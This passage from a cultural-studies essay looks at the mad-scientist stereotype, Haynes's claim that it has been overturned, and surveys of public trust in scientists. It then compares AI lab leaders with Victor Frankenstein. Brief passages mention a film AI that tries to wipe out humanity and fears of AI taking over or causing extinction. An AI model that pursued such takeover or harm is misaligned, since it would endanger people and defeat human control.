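| Warm | 4.07 | 4.83 | 5.03 |
| Cares about harm | 4.21 | 4.99 | 5.09 |
| Cares about fairness | 4.71 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| Cares about loyalty, authority and purity | 3.95 | 4.04 | 5.02 |

The scientist came first when participants were asked simply whether the person was moral, though his lead over the novelist was small enough to be chance. He came last on questions about particular moral concerns. Participants thus thought him more moral than their fellow citizens but less worried about hurting anyone. This sounds like a cold, able person, closer to Haynes's inhuman researcher than to her madman. His score for caring about harm was 4.21, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, which hardly suggests a villain.

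The kind of scientist made a larger difference. In an earlier study, from March 2018, 140 students in Amsterdam gave a typical scientist 5.10 for morality, which combined honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness. Half of them then rated a university scientist, who got 5.74, and the other half rated a scientist in the pharmaceutical industry, who got 4.12. Rutjens and colleagues conclude that people's idea of the typical scientist is closer to the industrial one. The ratings for competence and sociability support this, but the typical scientist's morality score is nearer to the university scientist's. Students may also think well of the people who teach them, and the pharmaceutical industry may not be typical of other industries.

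Rutjens and colleagues suggest that fiction may shape these opinions. Only 54 per cent of the Americans they asked to name three real scientists could do so, compared with 88 per cent of those asked to name three novelists. The first scientist who came to mind, most often Einstein, also got warmer ratings than the typical scientist. People who know of few real scientists may therefore draw on characters like Victor when they picture one. This is a reasonable guess, but the study did not test it, because the researchers did not measure what anyone had read or watched. People are also likely to name scientists they admire, which could explain the warmer ratings.

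The paper cites a 2015 European survey that is closer to Haynes's own theory. The survey found that half of EU citizens believed scientists "have a power that makes them dangerous." Haynes traces the master narrative to this fear, though the results can't show whether the stories cause the fear or only express it.

### Haynes's reversal

By the time of that survey, Haynes no longer thought the stereotype was dominant. In *Whatever happened to the "mad, bad" scientist?*, Haynes (2014) wrote that it had been "radically revised, even overturned" in the twenty-first century. She wrote that people now rarely feared or mocked scientists, and used real and fictional mathematicians as her examples. The article came out online in June 2014 and in print in 2016.

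Much of her evidence is lab-lit, realistic fiction about working scientists. Jennifer Rohn, a cell biologist who writes it, coined the term. Her novels *Experimental Heart* (2009) and *The Honest Look* (2010) follow young researchers who work on cancer and Alzheimer's under pressure to publish quickly. In Allegra Goodman's *Intuition* (2006), a colleague accuses a young scientist at an underfunded institute of falsifying his results. These characters have families, money worries and ethical problems, and science affects their lives much as any other job would. Haynes finds forerunners in C. P. Snow's novels and in Wells's *Ann Veronica* (1909).

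Rohn explains the rise of lab-lit by saying that once enough respected novelists had written it, other writers and publishers followed. In her 2015 essay, Haynes adds several reasons, many of which fit her theory that people feared scientists because they felt shut out of a powerful kind of knowledge. Television presenters such as Carl Sagan, Jane Goodall and David Attenborough made scientists familiar, and anyone can now read about medical research online. Scientists also learned to explain their work because they needed public support and money. If people feared scientists because they felt excluded, these changes should have made them less afraid.

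Her other reasons have more to do with what frightens people now. Writers who need a source of horror can use terrorists, gunmen, religious fanatics, banks or drug companies, and Haynes remarks that scientists, unlike these, need an ethics committee to approve their projects. Readers have also become used to discoveries that break taboos. She compares the reception of the contraceptive pill in the early 1960s with that of embryo selection in the 1990s. People who once blamed scientists for pesticides and radioactive contamination now tend to blame the scientists' employers, while novelists and filmmakers show scientists warning about climate change.

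### The 2017 edition

Haynes included this argument in a revised edition of her book, *From Madman to Crime Fighter* (2017), which covers works up to 2016. She describes a "cultural watershed" in attitudes to scientists over the previous two decades, though she concedes that the change is less marked in film. Broks wonders whether science communicators like himself helped bring it about by trying to engage the public.

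Sankaran objects to the new title. "From Faust to Strangelove" described a real sequence in time, but "From Madman to Crime Fighter" implies that one figure turned into the other, and she thinks the book doesn't support this, since it has plenty of madmen and crime fighters throughout. Haynes defended the change by saying that the book now went well past Kubrick's film, but Sankaran replies that adding "and Beyond" to the old title would have been enough.

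Joyner found the coverage of television weak and saw no excuse for leaving out *Doctor Who*. The omission matters more than he suggests, because Orthia had used the series six years earlier to challenge Haynes's reading of mad scientists.

The edition also adds a chapter on women, whom the first edition neglected. Haynes's seven types are all male, and she gives women scientists a separate set of stereotypes. Joyner reports that women scientists on screen are younger, more professional and more attractive than those in novels. They are still a minority on screen. The Scientist's *Female scientists on the big screen* cites a survey in which eleven of 60 films with scientists in them, made between 1929 and 2003, included a woman scientist. Many main characters in lab-lit are women, so part of the reversal may come from adding characters whom the old types never covered.

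Haynes is probably right that portrayals have become kinder, but her evidence for a reversal is thin. Her 2014 article discusses twelve novels, and one of them, William Boyd's *Brazzaville Beach*, came out in 1990, four years before *From Faust to Strangelove*. Several of the twelve are about people who study chimpanzees, dolphins or the stars. In the films Weingart studied, zoologists and astronomers were already mostly good people, and the suspicion fell on medical research, physics, chemistry and psychology. Mathematicians are even easier to portray kindly, since a proof can't physically hurt anyone. Rohn's novels about medical research are a better test, but there are only two.

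Some of the new figures had appeared in Haynes's earlier work. *Re-forming the Scientist*, a description of her next book, includes among them the well-meaning researcher whose discoveries are misused by military, political or industrial interests. Haynes had described this figure in 1994 as the helpless scientist, the twentieth century's addition to the stereotypes.

According to Frayling's *Mad, Bad and Dangerous*, companies also became villains in the 1970s, when films gave that role to both scientists and the corporations that controlled them. Turney pointed out in Times Higher Education in 1995 that the geneticist in *Jurassic Park* makes the dinosaurs because a capitalist, Hammond, leads him astray, while a mathematician sees most clearly what is wrong with the plan. By 2005, New Scientist's *Curse of the scientist!* reported that popular films no longer presented scientists as mad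 or evil. The change Haynes describes seems to have been gradual rather than a watershed, and to have started well before she noticed it.

The Amsterdam ratings also complicate her claim that blame has passed from scientists to their employers. The students rated the scientist in the pharmaceutical industry more than a point and a half lower than the one at a university, so any distrust they had of the drug company extended to its scientist.

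## AI researchers and lab leaders seen as Frankensteins, up to 2026

In 2014, Haynes declared the mad scientist stereotype overturned. In *Ex Machina*, a film from the same year, Nathan Bateman, head of a search company, builds female robots in a house reachable only by helicopter and abuses both the robots and a visiting employee. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) places him in a "Frankenstein-esque" role, along with the inventors in *Metropolis* (1927) and *A.I.* (2001).

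Cave and colleagues started with 1,413 popular or prize-winning films and picked out the 142 most influential that feature AI. In 86 of these, the audience learns who made the AI, giving 116 AI scientists between 1920 and 2020. Only nine, or 8 per cent, are female, compared with 22 per cent of real AI professionals. The category is loose, since it also includes robots, an alien, and ten companies where no particular scientist is in charge of the AI.

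The researchers classed 38 of the 116 as geniuses, 37 of them male. Tony Stark in *Iron Man* (2008), who designed his first circuit board at the age of four, is typical. In 19 films a man builds a human-like AI to satisfy a private wish, most often to replace someone he has lost. The researchers call this a god complex or "womb envy". Victor may have had a similar motive. Eileen Hunt, a political scientist who has written a book about *Frankenstein* and artificial life, argues in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025) that his mother's death led him to try to create life.

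The film study can't show whether Haynes was right about the change, because it counts women rather than villains and its percentages combine a whole century of films. Two-thirds of the AI scientists in those films weren't geniuses. Cave also thinks the films have influenced the people who run technology companies. In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, he says that technologists such as Elon Musk have "deliberately cultivated 'genius' personas" based on characters like Iron Man. That would be an odd choice of model, since Iron Man creates an AI that tries to wipe out humanity in a 2015 sequel.

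### What the public thinks of AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, did not set out to test whether people see AI scientists as Victors, but their survey comes close to doing so. They asked a national panel of American adults about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and again in February 2025 (1,716 people). Another round in November 2023, with 1,538 people, covered climate scientists. Participants responded to thirteen items on a five-point scale. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means that people expect the work to cause them. These are eight of the averages for 2025:

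| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Feeling superior | 2.70 | 2.75 |
| Taking responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 |

Competence was the AI scientists' best score and unintended consequences their worst. That profile, able but imprudent, suits Victor.

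The resemblance is weaker on the items closest to Haynes's description of Victor. She calls him unwilling to answer for his results, but AI scientists scored almost the same as other scientists on taking responsibility and on feeling superior. The widest gap was in trust, but that may simply be because much of the best-known AI research happens inside companies, and the Amsterdam students thought less of scientists in industry than of those at universities.

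Walter and colleagues did not ask what fiction people had read or watched, so their results can't show that stories caused these opinions. They did ask about news habits, which together with political ideology explained about 7 per cent of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38 per cent for scientists in general. They recorded the news habits in March 2023, before much of the coverage of AI, but the same data predicted opinions of other scientists fairly well. Other factors must account for most of the differences in how people see AI scientists. These could include films, using a chatbot or worrying about a job.

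Liberals and conservatives also disagreed less about AI scientists (a gap of 0.28 points) than about scientists in general (0.85). This might be because everyone grew up with the same story, or because the parties had not yet taken sides on AI.

Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults about the technology itself for a University of Wisconsin report, *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (June 2026). In October 2025 nearly 70 per cent expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended consequences, and 59 per cent thought it would cross boundaries that it should not. That sounds like the charge that Victor sought forbidden knowledge. Yet only about a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, and half disagreed.

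The Wisconsin researchers mention that Republicans and Democrats differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but they give no figures and report no rating of AI scientists. About 65 per cent of their respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, which is comparable to holding Frankenstein's Creature responsible for its actions.

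Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* considered science fiction the strongest influence on public opinion of AI, and they most often cited *The Terminator*. They described stories about evil machines with "invisible programmers". If they are right, people have learned from fiction to fear the machine more than its maker.

### Who makes the comparison

Comparisons between computers and the Creature are almost as old as the novel. Hunt says that the biographer Miranda Seymour found newspapers from the late 1820s and 1830s that compared Charles Babbage's calculating machines to the Creature.

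People who build AI tend to compare themselves with the physicists who built the atomic bomb rather than with Frankenstein. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. According to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, when people asked why he worked on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark, which Haynes quotes, that if a thing is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He has since stopped using it. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. Victor doesn't have that excuse, because nobody else in the novel was trying to create life.

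Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has likened himself to Leo Szilard, according to a book by the journalist Kevin Roose cited in *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026). Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, drafted the letter that launched the American bomb project, and later fought to restrain the bomb's use. He is a kinder comparison than Victor because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, so even someone who thinks he was wrong can see why he pushed for an American one.

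In Michigan Public's *Filmmaker Guillermo del Toro says 'I'd rather die' than use generative AI* (2025), the director said he wanted Victor's arrogance in his new *Frankenstein* to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros". He described Victor as "kind of blind", creating something without considering the consequences. He also added a character who is not in Shelley's novel, a war profiteer named Harlander who pays for the experiments because he wants to live forever. The film writer Scott Collura told WBUR that Harlander is essentially a venture capitalist.

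In December 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Makers Without Mercy* (2025) said that Musk, along with Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, shared Victor's belief "that intellect alone justifies power". By autumn 2026, several commentators were using the novel to discuss AI, but they disagreed about who Victor was. Garzón (2026), in *Have we lost control over AI?*, calls the monster a convenient story that distracts people from the doctor, meaning the companies. He finds it strange that the people who warn of extinction also have the greatest financial incentive to keep going. Patricca (2026), in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, takes the abandonment reading, that Victor's great failure was to walk away, and concludes, "We are Victor now." Luzzi (2026), in Time magazine's *AI's Frankenstein Moment*, recommends the novel as an aid to understanding and addressing AI.

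### Lab leaders and Victor's five traits

Haynes listed Victor's five traits in 2006, years before any of today's lab leaders ran an AI company. This report applies her list to them, so the judgments below are not hers.

Victor deludes himself that his work is purely for the good of humanity. He dreams of banishing disease, and calls wealth "an inferior object" beside the glory of doing it. Lab leaders make similar promises: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talks about solving diseases, and Amodei about fitting a century of progress into a decade. They also stand to make a great deal of money. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion on paper, though they have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity (d'Ancona, 2026, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*). Their motives are probably as mixed as Victor's. But people who say in public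 that their product could be catastrophic can hardly share his delusion that the work will only do good.

AI labs resemble Victor more closely in their secrecy. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it might find and exploit unpatched flaws in browsers and operating systems. Outsiders can't easily check a model they can't use. In *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, Herbst (2026) cites an Axios report that executives at several AI companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. But Victor worked alone, whereas Anthropic has 5,300 employees. Anthropic also announced that it was withholding the model and explained why, while Victor said nothing about the Creature even to save Justine.

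The obsession with finishing first fits lab leaders better than it fits Victor. Christopher DiCarlo, a philosopher who has written a book on the ethics of AI, told WBUR that about five of them are racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can think like humans. VandeHei sums up Sam Altman of OpenAI as "the biggest, fastest, at almost any cost". He writes that Amodei believes he must get there before the reckless do, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is running in a race he didn't want. Some of them may be racing more from fear of a rival than from obsession with the work.

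Victor shuts out anyone who might give him unwelcome ethical advice, and the comparison with AI leaders is weak on this point. AI companies employ researchers to look for dangers in their models. Amodei has published a call to "pace the frontier", which Alexander (2026) explains in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* as coordinating to slow AI progress. Anthropic also put a $200 million deal at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. But a leader can hear advice and still ignore it. DiCarlo, who drafted safeguards for such a machine in the 1990s, says the leaders are "not listening", though he considers Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, the most moral of them.

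Victor's refusal to take responsibility is the hardest trait to judge in AI leaders. Victor ran from the Creature on the first night, but AI companies keep working on their models and selling them. A leader who thinks a model is dangerous is therefore more likely to be at fault for carrying on than for running away. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes leaders as acknowledging that the technology could be catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. Galbraith (2026), in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, asks whether the companies that give the warnings should have to handle the risk themselves. Some leaders reply that regulation is society's job. That may be right, but they are still responsible for what they choose to build in the meantime.

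The leaders' public warnings are their clearest difference from Victor, who tells nobody his story until after the Creature has killed Elizabeth. Some critics dismiss the warnings as advertising, because an AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of office work. Alexander replies that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10 per cent or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not excuse the leaders, who cannot say, as Victor could, that they hadn't seen the danger coming.

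A researcher who fears the model he is building may be closer to Haynes's helpless scientist, who means well but loses control of the work. Garzón writes that both engineers and leaders at the major companies talk about AI wiping out humanity, and Herbst argues that the companies cannot stop because of how they were founded. Hassabis, as VandeHei describes him, also partly fits this type. But Möbius, in Dürrenmatt's play, shut himself in an asylum to keep his discoveries from being used. AI researchers can resign, as Hinton did, and are helpless only in that the work would go on without them. Many can also afford to leave. At the opening share price, Anthropic's employees were worth an average of $59 million each on paper.

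### Objections to the comparison

A story about one man may be a poor guide to an industry. Strange and Wondrous notes that people usually picture a genius acting alone and overlook his enablers. Modern Diplomacy likens three businessmen to Victor but says that Shelley's private tragedy "now feels structural". Personal blame can extend to talk of prosecution. Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official, named Altman, Musk and Amodei in a note saying that there are now tools to "criminally punish those who threaten our right to stay alive". Punishing all three would not remove their investors, their foreign rivals or the governments that want the technology.

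Somebody still has to decide what a company does. The Pentagon dispute supports both sides of this argument. Amodei's refusal shows that lab leaders have real choices, but OpenAI then took the business, so his refusal changed less than he might have hoped. Filmmakers have shown both sides. A company makes the AI in 32 of the films that Cave and colleagues studied, and del Toro gives Victor a rich backer without excusing him. Patricca's "we" is less useful, because treating everyone as Victor leaves no particular person responsible for acting.

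The comparison also makes it easy to dismiss a technical argument as an old story. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* described worries about robots taking over as "sci-fi-inspired fear", while allowing that they might be partly legitimate. Hunt uses the resemblance in the opposite way. She says that when Victor destroys the Creature's mate, he is conducting a thought experiment about intelligent beings that multiply and take over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made mainstream. This stretches the novel a little, since the Creature is stronger and hardier than a human but not superintelligent. A fear that appears in a novel can still be reasonable, but whether people will lose control of AI depends on how the systems work, and Shelley's novel offers no evidence about that.

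Another objection is that the comparison flatters lab leaders, because calling a man Frankenstein credits him with nearly godlike ability. Some critics suspect that lab leaders want to be seen this way. The New Republic made this complaint in an article titled *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. A Pentagon official meant it as an insult when he wrote that Amodei "has a God-complex", but the dispute helped Anthropic's image, and its chatbot reached the top of the app rankings. Cave and colleagues add that the image of the male genius may put women off working in AI.

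This objection applies more to the Victor of the films than to Shelley's. Public Books' *Victor Frankenstein, ABD* likens Shelley's Victor to today's tech disruptors because he is an undergraduate about to drop out, not the genius doctor of most adaptations. Few lab leaders would welcome the comparison, since he also panics and hides from what he has made.

That version of the story also keeps attention on what a maker owes, which is the best reason to keep using it. Hunt reads the novel as a study of neglect and abuse. Like Latour, she thinks people have a duty to bring up their technologies well, and she connects this with Alan Turing's 1948 proposal to train intelligent machines as people train children. A more modest version of this duty, in which a company remains responsible for a model after releasing it, doesn't require believing that AI can suffer. Garzón's complaint about the forgotten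 doctor also applies to AI companies. If people hold an AI system responsible for its decisions, as most Americans in the Wisconsin survey would, they may ask too little of the company that built it.
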